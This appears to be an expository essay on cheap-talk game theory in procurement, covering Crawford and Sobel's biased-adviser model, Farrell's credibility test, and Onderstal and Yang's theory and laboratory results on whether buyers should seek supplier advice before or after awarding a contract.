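# Cheap talk before and after the contract when the agent knows the specification better than the principal

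## Specifications, contracts and cheap talk

A firm that buys a custom IT system needs a supplier, a price and a design. Suppliers who have built similar systems often know better than the firm which design would suit it, for example how much capacity it needs or which of its old programs are worth connecting. The firm can ask them, but nothing obliges them to answer truthfully, and the design affects their costs and sometimes the price they get. The economics of contracts and of strategic communication addresses whether asking helps and whether the firm should ask before or after it signs.

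Economists call the firm in this case the *principal*, the party who wants the work done and receives its value. The supplier is the *agent*, the party hired to do the work. The *specification* describes what the agent is to make or do, and both the value to the principal and the cost to the agent depend on it.

Goldberg (1977), in *Competitive Bidding and the Production of Precontract Information*, treated competitive bidding as a mixed class of devices for passing information between organisations. He wrote that the purchaser seldom cares about price alone, even when the contract is simple. When the contract is complex, such as a fifteen-year cable television franchise, the information problems tend to dominate.

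A firm that could write a complete contract would need much less advice. It would list every circumstance that bears on the design, specify a design for each, and leave a court to check afterwards that the supplier had delivered the right one. Real contracts are *incomplete*, and Blume, Deimen and Inoue (2021), in *Contracts versus Communication*, distinguish two ways this can happen. A contract can have gaps, where it prescribes nothing for some circumstances, or coarse clauses, which give one instruction for a range of circumstances that call for different treatment. Custom software is one of their examples. They treat language as the obstacle, since the firm and the supplier may understand each other perfectly in a jargon that no court could apply.

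The parties can still talk about whatever the contract leaves open. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines a *cheap-talk* game as one in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the signals they send. The messages bind nobody, the listener cannot verify them on arrival, and they cost the sender the same whatever their content. A warranty is not cheap talk, because it costs more to honour on a bad product than on a good one. A test report that only a supplier with a working system could produce is not cheap talk either. A supplier's statement that "you need the larger server" is cheap talk, but it can still be worth hearing, since the firm may act on it and the supplier cares how the firm acts.

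Onderstal and Yang (2020), in *Cheap-talk Communication in Procurement*, compare three ways of buying when the suppliers know the best specification and the principal does not:

- *No communication.* The principal picks a specification on what she already knows and then runs an auction in which the suppliers bid the price down.
- *Communication before the contract* (ex ante). Every candidate sends her a recommendation that commits neither side. She picks the specification and then holds the auction.
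- *Communication after the contract* (ex post). She auctions a project whose specification is still open. The winner sends a recommendation, and she picks.

All three involve taking advice rather than delegating, because the principal, not the agent, makes the final choice of specification.

European public procurement has rough counterparts to both kinds of talk. According to Onderstal and Yang, an authority awarding a complex contract may hold a *competitive dialogue*, in which it talks with suppliers before they submit final tenders, or use a *negotiated procedure*, in which it may discuss the specifics of the contract with selected suppliers. When they wrote, the EU's tender database listed 273 open calls with a competitive dialogue and 4,261 with a negotiated procedure. They modelled communication before the contract on the dialogue and communication after it on the negotiated procedure.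 The second match is loose because the auction in their model settles the price before the winner gives any advice, whereas talks in a negotiated procedure may well cover the price too.

How much the principal should trust the agent's advice depends on how the agent's costs vary with the specification. In an *aligned setting*, with the price fixed, the agent's cost is lowest at the specification that is best for the principal. Onderstal and Yang's example is an IT system whose complexity makes it more expensive for the supplier to build and for the buyer to maintain. In a *misaligned setting*, with the price fixed, the agent's cost is highest at the specification that is best for the principal. For example, a better machine costs more to deliver but saves the buyer maintenance later. The condition that the price is fixed is important because the agent's interest in the specification can reverse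 when the contract is awarded.

### How much a biased adviser can reveal

In the standard model of cheap talk, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, the receiver takes an action, and the action determines how well both do. The model includes no contract or price.

Let the state *t* be the size of system that suits the firm best, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The firm chooses a size *a* and loses (*a* − *t*)². The supplier, as adviser, loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². The *bias* *b* is the distance between the sizes that the two parties prefer in the same state. Take *b* = 1/20, so the supplier always wants a system larger than the one that suits the firm best by a twentieth of the scale.

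Exact, honest reports cannot last here. If the firm believed every number it heard, a supplier who knew that *t* was 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly the system it wanted. A firm that expected this would subtract 0.05 from every report, the supplier would then add 0.10 instead, and the exaggeration would keep growing.

Crawford and Sobel proved that vague statements can persist in equilibrium, where the sender divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which one contains the state. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.) With *b* = 1/20, the supplier can use at most three informative messages, which could be "small" for states from 0 to 0.133, "medium" from 0.133 to 0.467, and "large" from 0.467 to 1. The firm responds to each with the midpoint of its interval,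 which is 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733.

The supplier has no reason to lie, because at each cut-off it is indifferent between the two neighbouring answers. At the first cut-off, *t* = 0.133, it would like a system of size 0.183. Answering "small" gets it 0.067, which is 0.117 too little, and "medium" gets it 0.300, which is 0.117 too much. If the state is slightly lower it prefers "small", and if slightly higher, "medium", as the equilibrium requires. At the second cut-off, *t* = 0.467, the supplier wants 0.517, and both neighbouring answers give a size that is 0.217 away.

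The intervals grow as one moves up the scale. At any cut-off, the supplier's favourite size has to lie halfway between the two midpoints on either side of it:

(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + 2*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁) / 4 = *t*ᵢ + *b*

Rearranging this shows that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, which here is 0.2. The three lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. A fourth interval does not fit because, even if the lowest had no length, the other three would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale. In general, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Intuitively, the intervals are shortest, and the advice most precise, at the bottom of the scale because an adviser who leans towards larger systems is most believable when it recommends a small one.

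The same model also has an equilibrium with two messages and another in which the supplier conveys no information. The losses below follow from the formulas above.

| Messages that carry information | Cut-offs | Sizes the firm chooses | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| Two | 0.400 | 0.200, 0.700 | 0.023 |
| Three | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.300, 0.733 | 0.016 |

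Three vague messages thus remove about four fifths of the loss from ignorance, even though nobody can check them. The supplier's average loss exceeds the firm's by *b*², or 0.0025, in every row, so both parties prefer the equilibrium with three messages before the supplier learns the state. A smaller bias permits finer advice, and no informative equilibrium exists when *b* is 1/4 or more.

### Babbling and Farrell's test

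The top row of the table is a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, however close the two parties' interests. Neither the firm nor the supplier can do better by changing course alone, because the firm has no reason to follow random recommendations and the supplier has no reason to make informative ones that the firm will ignore.

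The firm learns a good deal in one equilibrium and nothing in another, which makes it hard to predict whether advice will help. Comparing the parties' average gains does not quite settle which equilibrium to expect because, as Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) point out in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, some type of sender always gets its favourite action under babbling. In the worked case, the supplier who knows that *t* = 0.45 wants a size of 0.50, which it gets under babbling, while the three-message equilibrium gives it 0.30. The usual refinements of game theory do not help either. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that nobody was supposed to send, but since messages do not directly affect payoffs, one can always rewrite an equilibrium, without changing its outcome, so that every message is sent by some type of sender.

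Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumed that the players already share a language, so an unexpected message, a *neologism*, still has a clear literal meaning. The receiver only has to decide whether to believe it. The neologism "the state is in set S" is credible if every sender whose state lies in S would gain by being believed, and every sender whose state lies outside S would rather keep its equilibrium payoff. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists against it.

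*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-interest game with two equally likely states, high and low, and two actions. Both players get 2 if the action matches the state and 0 if it does not. In the babbling equilibrium, each expects 1. Suppose the sender unexpectedly says "the state is high". If the receiver believes it, a sender in the high state gets 2 instead of 1, while a sender in the low state gets 0 instead of 1. Only a truthful sender would want to say it, so the receiver should believe it, and the babbling equilibrium fails the test.

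But the test can reject every equilibrium. Chen and colleagues note that it does so in the uniform-quadratic case, worked through above, whenever there is more than one equilibrium. For example, with *b* = 1/20, the credible neologism against babbling is "the state is above 0.6". The firm would respond with 0.8, and the supplier prefers 0.8 to 0.5 in exactly those states. Against the three-message equilibrium, "the state is above 0.756" is credible. The firm would choose 0.878 instead of 0.733, and only suppliers for whom the statement is true would want that. Adding this message to the existing three would not give a new equilibrium, because "large" would then mean 0.467 to 0.756, the firm would respond to it with a smaller system, and the old cut-offs would no longer hold.

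Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, *no incentive to separate*: the sender with the lowest state must like the equilibrium at least as much as having the receiver know its state. In the worked case, a supplier with *t* = 0 wants 0.05, and the firm would choose 0 if it knew the state. With three messages the supplier gets 0.067, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is. It gets 0.2 with two messages and 0.5 with none, which are both further away, so only the three-message equilibrium meets the condition. Chen and colleagues' deeper justification is that the condition emerges if a few senders are always honest and a few receivers always trusting, or if lying has a small cost, as those fractions or that cost shrink to zero.

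Gordon and colleagues reached the same equilibrium from different assumptions. They assumed that both players respect the ordinary order of messages, so that a higher message never goes with a lower state and never leads to a lower action. Under the regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic case satisfies, repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies then leaves only the equilibrium with the most messages. Players who keep adjusting to each other's last move also reach it. Senders biased toward higher actions use only the highest messages available, and receivers discount them accordingly.

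So the case for expecting informative talk, where it is possible, does not depend on Farrell's test alone. Onderstal and Yang do use that test, but their model has a few possible specifications instead of a continuum, and some equilibria pass. When several pass, they select the most informative. Because several suppliers give advice before the award, Onderstal and Yang also check whether any group of suppliers could jointly send a credible neologism. An equilibrium is *group neologism-proof* if no group can upset it in this way.

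The test has some experimental support. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheaptalk games*, found that people play a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it is neologism-proof. When senders deviated from the equilibrium, the credibility of the available neologism predicted how they did so, and receivers' behaviour indicated that they understood the senders' motives. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from small games with one sender, so it is weaker evidence about several rival suppliers who advise a buyer and then bid against one another.

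### Three meanings of "partial misalignment"

People often describe an adviser's interests as "partly" opposed to those of the person asking, which can mean any of at least three situations that call for different remedies.

In Crawford and Sobel's case, the supplier's bias is small and constant, so it wants a somewhat larger system than the firm does in every state. The firm learns the rough size but never the exact one. Demanding a precise figure does not help, because the supplier cannot credibly give one. The advice becomes more precise only if the bias shrinks.

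**Conflict in some states only.** Suppose the best system for the firm may be small, medium or large. The supplier has a medium system in stock and would rather sell that when a small one is best, but agrees with the firm in the other two cases. The firm can then trust a recommendation of "large", because the supplier does not want to build a large system when a small or medium one is best. But the firm cannot learn from the supplier's advice whether it needs a small or a medium system. It may be able to use the contract to deal with the case where a small one is best.

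Blume and colleagues give a related three-state example with the roles reversed: the principal has the information and the agent acts on it. The agent wants the action to match the state, but the principal wants the action that fits the next state up, so she cannot credibly report all three states. A single clause that fixes her favourite action for the middle state solves this problem. She then only has to report the lowest and highest states, and she no longer gains by misreporting the lowest, because the only lie left, "highest", would lead to a higher action than she wants.

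**Agreement on the specification and conflict over the price.** Suppose a simple system suits the firm best and costs the supplier 60 to build, while an elaborate one would cost the supplier 100. If the firm has already signed at a fixed price and then asks what to build, the supplier saves 40 by telling the truth, so it has no bias in Crawford and Sobel's sense. If the firm asks before signing, the answer also affects the price. A firm that knows the simple system will do expects a price nearer to 60, so the supplier may do better by hiding this. In Crawford and Sobel's model a message can change only the action, but here it can also change the price. A supplier whose interests match the firm's on the design may therefore still have good reason to mislead the firm about it if asked before the contract is signed.

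## Why the timing of advice changes the supplier's incentive

When a buyer asks for advice before she signs, the supplier's answer can affect the price as well as the design. Onderstal and Yang studied how this affects honesty by modelling several suppliers who advise one buyer and compete for her contract. They first released the paper in February 2020 and revised it in October 2022. The publication list on the Tinbergen Institute's *Sander Onderstal* page runs into 2026 and has no journal version, so the argument is worth checking by hand, and its central step takes only two lines of algebra.

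### The model

The buyer wants a project built at one of several locations along a line. "Location" can stand for any feature of the specification, such as how centralised a new IT system should be. One location, X, suits her best, and the project is worth less to her the further it is from X. She knows only how likely each location is to be X. The suppliers all know which location is X, and each knows that the others know it.

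If the project stands at a distance *d* from X, it costs supplier *i*

*t*ᵢ × *f*(*d*)

The factor *f*(*d*) is the same for every supplier, while *t*ᵢ is private and varies between suppliers. Onderstal and Yang suggest thinking of *f* as the hours the project takes and *t*ᵢ as supplier *i*'s hourly cost, which depends, for instance, on its other work. The factor *f* rises with distance from X in the aligned setting and falls in the misaligned setting.

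The buyer chooses the supplier through a descending auction. The price starts high and falls until only one supplier remains, and that supplier wins at the price where its last rival dropped out. A supplier can do no better than to stay in until the price reaches its own cost. The supplier with the lowest *t* therefore wins and is paid a price equal to the runner-up's cost. Revenue equivalence, a standard result in auction theory, extends the conclusions to many other auction formats.

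As in the previous section, the buyer can hold this auction without advice, after hearing from every supplier, or before hearing from the winner. In the last case, the location is still undecided when the suppliers bid. In its message, a supplier either recommends a location or declines to recommend one.

### Cost gaps before the award, cost levels after it

Call the lowest and second-lowest values of *t* in the auction *t*₁ and *t*₂. If the suppliers already know the location when they bid, the price is *t*₂*f*(*d*) and the winner's cost is *t*₁*f*(*d*). The winner earns

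(*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *f*(*d*)

If the auction has already fixed a price *P* and the buyer then picks the location, the winner earns

*P* − *t*₁ × *f*(*d*)

A higher *f* raises the winner's profit if the specification is set before the award and lowers it if the specification is set afterwards. Before the award, a costly specification widens the gap between the winner's cost and the runner-up's, and the buyer pays the winner for that gap. After the award, the other suppliers' costs no longer matter, and the winner has to pay for every extra hour itself.

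Before the award, every supplier wants *f* to be as large as possible, even though it does not yet know whether it will win. A losing supplier earns nothing wherever the project is located, the winner earns more when *f* is larger, and the location does not affect who wins.

Suppose there are three suppliers, with *t* equal to 20, 30 and 40, and three locations, Left, Middle and Right, one step apart. X is Right. In the aligned setting *f* = 1 + *d*, and in the misaligned setting *f* = 3 − *d*. The table gives the winner's earnings. Its fixed prices are those that would result if the suppliers had expected the project to go to Right in the aligned setting and to Middle in the misaligned one.

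| Where the project goes | Aligned, location known before bidding | Aligned, price already fixed at 30 | Misaligned, location known before bidding | Misaligned, price already fixed at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (best for the buyer) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Middle | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 |
| Left | 30 | −30 | 10 | 40 |

In the aligned setting, a supplier asked before the auction would like the buyer to build at Left, the worst place for her. After winning at a price of 30, the same supplier would lose money anywhere except Right, so it has a strong incentive to recommend Right. In the misaligned setting, the suppliers do best before the auction if the buyer builds at Right, but afterward the winner would prefer that she build at Left.

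This reversal depends on the assumption that *f* multiplies *t*ᵢ, so a specification that takes more hours also widens the cost gap between an efficient supplier and an inefficient one. If the specification instead added the same sum to every supplier's cost, such as a licence with a fixed list price, the auction would pass that sum on to the buyer in full, and the winner would earn *t*₂ − *t*₁ whichever specification the buyer chose. Before the award, the suppliers would then have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, but after it the winner would still want the cheaper version. How far a buyer can trust early advice therefore depends on which specification would separate the suppliers' costs the most, and that need not be the most expensive one.

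### When truthful advice survives

Without communication (Proposition 1), the buyer picks the location with the highest expected value, and each supplier bids down to its cost there. Strictly, she should also account for the expected price, since it depends on the location too, but in the numerical cases below she chooses Middle either way.

Farrell's test, from the previous section, helps show what talk adds. Suppose the buyer expects to learn nothing and plans to build at Middle, but then hears a claim that X is Right. She should believe it if only suppliers for whom it is true would want her to. This condition holds when suppliers want the project close to X, because they gain from a move to Right if X is Right and lose if X is Middle or Left. When they want the project far from X, only suppliers for whom the claim is false want her to believe it, since they would rather she stayed at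 Middle if X is Right.

In the aligned setting, the buyer can rely on advice only if it comes after the auction. Before the auction, the suppliers want distance, and Onderstal and Yang show that no equilibrium in which the buyer learns anything useful passes their version of the test (Proposition 2). Afterward, the winner wants X and recommends it, and the buyer follows the recommendation (Proposition 3). The suppliers foresee this and bid as if the location were already settled at X. The buyer gets the location she values most, and she pays a lower price because it is also the cheapest place to build. Late communication is therefore better for her than early communication or none, which are worth the same to her (Proposition 4).

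In the misaligned setting, late advice fails for the same reason that early advice failed before. The winner wants distance, the buyer knows it, and she builds at her default location whatever the winner recommends (Proposition 6). Early advice can work, but only if the buyer would act on the truth once she had it. The suppliers want the project at X because their cost gaps are widest there. That also makes X the dearest location for her, and a buyer who learned that X was Right might decide to build somewhere cheaper. Proposition 5 therefore requires, for every alternative location *x* at a distance *d* from X, that

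value at X − value at *x* ≥ [*f*(0) − *f*(*d*)] × E[*t*₂]

The left side is her gain from getting the location right. The right side is the expected rise in price, where E[*t*₂] is the expected value of the second-lowest *t*. If the inequality holds, truthful advice from all the suppliers is an equilibrium and passes the test.

More competition makes the condition easier to meet, because the runner-up tends to be cheaper when there are more suppliers. If *t* is spread evenly from 10 to 40, E[*t*₂] is 30 with two suppliers, 25 with three, 22 with four and 20 with five. For example, a buyer might lose 24 for each step away from X but save one unit of *f*. With three suppliers, moving a step closer to X gains her 24 and costs her 25, so she would use honest advice to get as far from X as she could, and the suppliers would stop giving it. With four suppliers, the same step costs her only 22,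 so she would use the advice to move closer to X, and the suppliers can advise her honestly.

When the inequality is strict for every alternative, early communication gives the buyer a higher expected profit than late communication or none (Proposition 7). When it fails or holds with equality for every alternative, all three give her the same expected profit. Proposition 7 does not cover the mixed cases, where she would give up X for some locations but not others. Early communication is thus most promising when many suppliers compete, the buyer cares a lot about the specification, and the right specification costs only slightly more than the wrong one.

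### Working the numbers

Onderstal and Yang chose parameters for their experiment that make the two settings near mirror images. There are three suppliers and three locations, each location is equally likely to be X, and the buyer's default is Middle. Without information, she is therefore right one time in three and one step off otherwise.

In the aligned setting, a project at X is worth 260 to the buyer, and each step away from X reduces that value by 60. Since *t* runs from 10 to 60, E[*t*₂] is 35. At Middle, she loses 40 of the 260 on average. The factor *f* = 1 + *d* averages 5/3 there, so the expected price is about 58, leaving her 260 − 40 − 58 = 162. If she learns X after the award, she gets the full 260 for a price of 35, leaving her 225.

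In the misaligned setting, a project at X is worth 300 to the principal, each step away from X lowers that value by 120, and *t* runs from 10 to 40, so E[*t*₂] is 25. A project at Middle is worth 80 less on average. The factor *f* = 3 − *d* averages 7/3 at Middle, so the expected price is again about 58 and she is again left with 162. If the suppliers tell her X before the auction, she gets the full 300 and pays an expected 3 × 25 = 75, which leaves 225. Proposition 5's condition holds easily, since a step towards X is worth 120 to her and raises the expected price by 25.

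| Setting and timing of advice | Location | Average value to the buyer | Average price | Buyer's expected profit | Each supplier's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, none or before | Middle | 220 | 58 | 162 | 6.94 |
| Aligned, after | X | 260 | 35 | 225 | 4.17 |
| Misaligned, none or after | Middle | 220 | 58 | 162 | 5.83 |
| Misaligned, before | X | 300 | 75 | 225 | 7.50 |

Good advice is worth 63 points to the buyer in either setting, but the gain has different sources. In the aligned setting, she gains 40 points from the better location and 23 from a lower price. Part of that saving comes at the expense of the suppliers, who each expect to earn 4.17 instead of 6.94, which is why they keep quiet when she asks before the contract. In the misaligned setting, she gains 80 points from the better location but pays 17 more, and the suppliers also gain from honest advice.

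Suppliers have much less at stake in their advice before the award than after it. In the misaligned setting the expected gap between the two lowest values of *t* is about 7.5, and each supplier has a one-in-three chance of winning. Moving the project a step closer to X is therefore worth about 2.5 points to a supplier that gives early advice. After the award the winner bears its own *t* for every step, which is about 17.5 points in this setting and 22.5 in the aligned one. The incentive that should keep late advice honest in the aligned setting is thus roughly nine times as strong as the one that should keep early advice honest in the misaligned setting. In theory this difference does not matter, because any gain is enough in equilibrium. It may matter to people, and in the laboratory late advice worked as predicted while early advice did not.

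The auction price can also reveal information about X. The suppliers know X when they bid, so if they all expect the buyer to build at Middle in the misaligned setting, a price below 30 can arise only when X is Left or Right. With these numbers, knowing this doesn't help the buyer, because her expected loss is 120 wherever she builds. She is sure to lose 120 at Middle, and at either end she loses nothing or 240 with equal probability. If Right were much more likely than Left, she could respond to a low price by building at Right, and Proposition 6, in which the buyer always builds at her default location, would need adjusting.

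### Why three honest suppliers might not stay honest

The prediction that early advice fails in the aligned setting depends on which equilibrium one selects. Onderstal and Yang point out that there is also an equilibrium in which every supplier truthfully recommends X. With three suppliers, the buyer follows the majority, so if two suppliers name X, the third cannot change the outcome by naming something other than X and might as well tell the truth.

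The construction needs at least three suppliers. With two, a buyer who hears "Left" from one and "Right" from the other cannot tell who lied. If she builds at Left, the supplier who says "Left" gains by lying whenever X is Right. If she builds at Right, the other supplier gains by lying whenever X is Left. If she builds at Middle, each supplier gains from the same lie.

Farrell's original test applies to one sender at a time. It cannot remove the truthful equilibrium with three suppliers, because the buyer learns from the other two honest reports what a lone deviator wants to hide. Onderstal and Yang remove this equilibrium with the group version of the test, which allows any coalition of suppliers to send a credible joint message. If all three recommend nothing, the buyer builds at Middle. That doubles *f* when X is Left or Right and leaves it unchanged when X is Middle, so each supplier's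 expected profit rises from 4.17 to 6.94.

How convincing this is depends on whether rival suppliers can coordinate without talking to each other. Onderstal and Yang describe such a joint message as a form of collusion, possibly tacit. But the truthful equilibrium is fragile even without coalitions, because a supplier gains nothing from either honesty or lying when the others are certain to tell the truth. If there is a small chance that one of the others makes a mistake, a third supplier's report sometimes decides the outcome, and that supplier would then prefer to have sided with the mistake. In the misaligned setting, a small chance of error instead encourages honesty, because a supplier whose report is decisive wants it to be true.

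The number of advisers therefore matters less than one might expect. In the misaligned setting, one supplier's early advice can be as informative as three suppliers', because that supplier already wants the buyer to know X. In the aligned setting, a single early adviser would mislead the buyer if she listened. Adding two more gives her a check, but it works only as long as all three advisers expect it to.

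### Advisers who lean in different directions

The suppliers in this model all know X and all lean the same way, which makes a second opinion unhelpful. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan 1999) shows why by adding a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both experts know the state perfectly and speak publicly in turn, so the second hears the first. No equilibrium of this game is fully revealing. If both experts lean the same way, the decision maker does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. Before anyone learns the state, even the more biased expert would agree that the decision maker should consult only the other.

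Krishna and Morgan's first example can be compared with the single adviser of the previous section. The state lies between 0 and 1, and the two experts have upward biases of 1/40 and 1/9. In the equilibrium they describe, the decision maker learns which of four intervals contains the state, with cut-offs at about 0.006, 0.122 and 0.339, so she cannot distinguish between states above 0.339. With only the less biased expert, there is also an equilibrium with four intervals, but the cut-offs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The decision maker's average loss is about 0.025 in the two-expert equilibrium, roughly three times the 0.008 she loses with the less biased expert alone.

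A decision maker always gains by consulting two experts who lean in opposite directions, unless both are extremists. Even if neither expert would reveal anything alone, together they can reveal the state exactly over part of the range. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate in which experts can rebut each other may reveal the state over the whole range.

This can be reconciled with Onderstal and Yang's guess that early advice would be ineffective if suppliers specialised and so preferred different locations. A supplier that builds only one kind of system well wants the buyer to choose that kind whatever X is, and Krishna and Morgan find no gain from consulting two experts this extreme who favour opposite choices. Suppliers with mild, opposite preferences might help the buyer more, although Krishna and Morgan's model has no auction in which an honest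 report also affects the price.

A specification with more than one dimension gives the buyer another option. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with several senders and several dimensions, full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a buyer must choose both the capacity and the security of a system. One supplier always wants more capacity than she does but agrees with her about security, while another agrees with her about capacity but not security. She can ask each supplier about the dimension on which they agree and believe both answers. This doesn't work in Onderstal and Yang's model, which has one dimension and suppliers who all want the same thing. Even with several dimensions, it might not work before an auction, because truthful advice about security may change what the winner earns.

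### Repeated dealings, reopened prices and other uses of advice

Buyer and suppliers meet only once in the model. Onderstal and Yang expect that a supplier known to the buyer by name might tell the truth to build a reputation. This is plausible because lying gains so little. In the aligned setting, an early lie that moves the project one step gains a supplier about 4 points on average, and a little future business could outweigh that. But for reputation to work, the buyer has to find out afterwards what X was, and a buyer who has used an unsuitable IT system for five years may still not know which design would have suited her.

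They also suggest that she could admit to the auction only those suppliers whose recommendation matches the majority's. This would give each supplier a reason to agree with the others, but not necessarily to tell the truth. If three suppliers recommended Middle every time, all three would get in and she would learn nothing from their advice.

Late advice relies on a fixed price. If the contract instead pays the winner its cost plus a percentage, the winner in the aligned setting earns more when the project takes more hours, so its advice after the award becomes as suspect as its advice before. A fixed price also requires the suppliers to trust the buyer. In the earlier example, the supplier that won at 30 loses money unless she follows its recommendation. Suppliers who doubt that she will listen have to bid higher, which reduces her saving.

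The buyer in this model can use advice only to choose the location. She runs the same auction whatever she hears, and a report about X reveals nothing about any one supplier's private *t*. Yan (2026), in *Pre-auction strategic communication*, studied a case where talk is riskier for the speaker. Bidders tell a seller about their own valuations, and she then decides whether to hold an auction or take an outside option, such as a negotiated sale. If she can design the auction freely, each bidder conveys only whether its valuation exceeds a threshold, and she holds the auction only if all of them report that it does. More detailed communication fails because the best auction for her demands more from a bidder who has revealed a high valuation, so each bidder would prefer that she hear good news about the others.

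In Yan's model with two bidders, the seller does better if she commits in advance to an auction with the same reserve price for everyone. In procurement the buyer runs the auction, and the private information here concerns specifications rather than valuations, so the result applies only by analogy. Still, talks before a tender often cover the supplier's costs as well as the buyer's needs. EU procurement law requires authorities to treat bidders equally, and a buyer bound by such a rule has less scope to use what a supplier disclosed against that supplier once bidding starts.

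## The laboratory test of advice before and after the contract

In theory, a buyer should ask for advice after awarding the contract when interests are aligned and before awarding it when they are misaligned. Onderstal and Yang tested this rule on 160 undergraduates at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. When interests were aligned, advice after the award worked almost exactly as predicted. Advice before the award made no measurable difference when interests were misaligned, although it should have been worth just as much to the buyer.

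### How the experiment ran

Each group had one buyer and three suppliers, who kept their roles and stayed together for all 40 rounds. Ten groups took part in each of four treatments, which combined aligned or misaligned interests with advice before or after the auction. The values and costs were those used in the previous section.

The first nine rounds were practice. The buyer only watched while the suppliers bid for the project at every combination of best and actual location. In the next seven rounds, she chose a location without advice. In the last 24, she received advice, always before the auction in some groups and always after it in others. At the end of each round, the whole group learned where X had been, what the suppliers had recommended, where the buyer had built, and what she and the winner had earned.

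A supplier could recommend Left, Middle or Right, or choose "no recommendation". Three messages would have been enough for every equilibrium in the theory. Onderstal and Yang added the fourth because people are reluctant to lie, which let a supplier hide X without saying anything false.

The suppliers had no names or numbers, so a buyer could not tell which of them had misled her in an earlier round. This anonymity fits the theory, which is about a single encounter. Suppliers on average earned no more than the theory allows, so they do not seem to have colluded. Because the suppliers were anonymous, the results provide little evidence about a buyer who has dealt with the same firms for years.

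Participants earned 104.6 yuan on average for about two hours, based on 15 randomly drawn rounds. In the misaligned groups with early advice, honesty would have earned the buyer about 19 yuan more over the session than babbling, and each supplier about 15 yuan more.

### What buyers earned

| Setting and timing of advice | Average profit without advice | Average profit with advice | Predicted profit with advice |
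|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, after the auction | 145.73 | 217.71 | 225 |
| Aligned, before the auction | 149.96 | 157.95 | 162 |
| Misaligned, before the auction | 160.96 | 151.57 | 225 |
| Misaligned, after the auction | 142.67 | 145.02 | 162 |

In the aligned setting, late advice raised the buyer's profit by 72 points, while early advice raised it by a statistically insignificant 8. The rounds without advice always came first, so practice could explain part of these gains. But the groups with late advice also earned 60 points more than the groups with early advice, which had practised just as long. The theory had predicted a difference of 63 points.

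Neither kind of advice helped in the misaligned setting. The paper's text mislabels two of these comparisons, but its table of average profits is clear. The fall from 160.96 to 151.57 does not show that early advice did harm, because the average profits of the two sets of misaligned groups already differed by 18 points before any advice arrived, when both were playing the same game with the same random draws.

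The experiment was large enough to detect the predicted benefit of early advice. In the misaligned setting, the prediction was that early advice would be worth 63 points more than late advice, but the standard errors imply that the difference was between −7 and 20 points.

The auctions are unlikely to explain the results. If suppliers bid down to their costs, a buyer should average about 141 points over the nine practice rounds in either setting, and the four treatments averaged between 137 and 142. Buyers did earn less than the predicted 162 when they chose without advice, probably because some of them built at Left or Right on a hunch, which earns an uninformed buyer only about 130 on average.

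### What suppliers recommended

| Setting and timing of advice | Named X | One step off | Two steps off | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, after the auction | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Aligned, before the auction | 42.1% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 13.2% |
| Misaligned, before the auction | 35.6% | 25.0% | 24.2% | 15.3% |
| Misaligned, after the auction | 27.9% | 32.9% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

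After winning in the aligned setting, suppliers told the truth 94.2% of the time and almost never lied. The other shares are harder to interpret, because a supplier who names a location at random is right one time in three. Among suppliers who recommended a location before the auction, just under half named X in the aligned setting and 42% did so in the misaligned one. Both shares are above one third, so the advice seems to carry a little information.

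The buyer could hardly use this advice. If the suppliers had named positions at random, near misses would have been twice as common as recommendations for the opposite end, but the two were about equally common. A buyer who heard "Left" therefore had nearly as much reason to suspect Right as to believe Left, and knowing that X is at one end or the other does not help her choose between them. Onderstal and Yang measured how far the average recommendation moved when X moved one step to the right. In the aligned setting, it moved 0.99 steps for late advice and 0.08 for early advice. In the misaligned setting, it moved −0.02 steps for late advice and 0.01 for early advice.

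Three of the four treatments came out much as the theory predicted. The exception was early advice under misaligned interests, where the theory predicted that all three suppliers would always tell the truth.

### Why early advice did not improve

None of the ten groups reached honest advice in 24 rounds with full feedback. For each step that X moved, the average recommendation moved 0.05 steps in the wrong direction in the first twelve rounds with advice and 0.06 steps in the right direction in the last twelve. The change is marginally significant, but at that pace the groups would have needed about a hundred more rounds to become honest.

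Onderstal and Yang also sorted the 30 suppliers in this treatment by how often they named X. Two named it in at least three quarters of the rounds, 11 named a wrong location that often, and 17 fell in between. Some of the 11 may have named locations at random rather than set out to lie. A supplier who chose at random in every round would be wrong two thirds of the time on average, and about one in four such suppliers would be wrong in at least three quarters of the rounds by luck. When they sorted the two halves of the session separately, five suppliers had moved from the middle group to mostly truthful and four from the middle group to mostly lying.

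Buyers mostly built at Middle and paid little attention to the suppliers' advice, even when most suppliers agreed with each other. This was sensible, given how poor the advice was. It also gave suppliers no reason to become honest, since the buyer would have built at Middle anyway.

Babbling fails Farrell's test in this treatment, but the test assumes that a supplier can send an unexpected message. The suppliers in the laboratory had only four messages and already used all four as noise, so a supplier who had worked out the argument for honesty could not explain it to the buyer.

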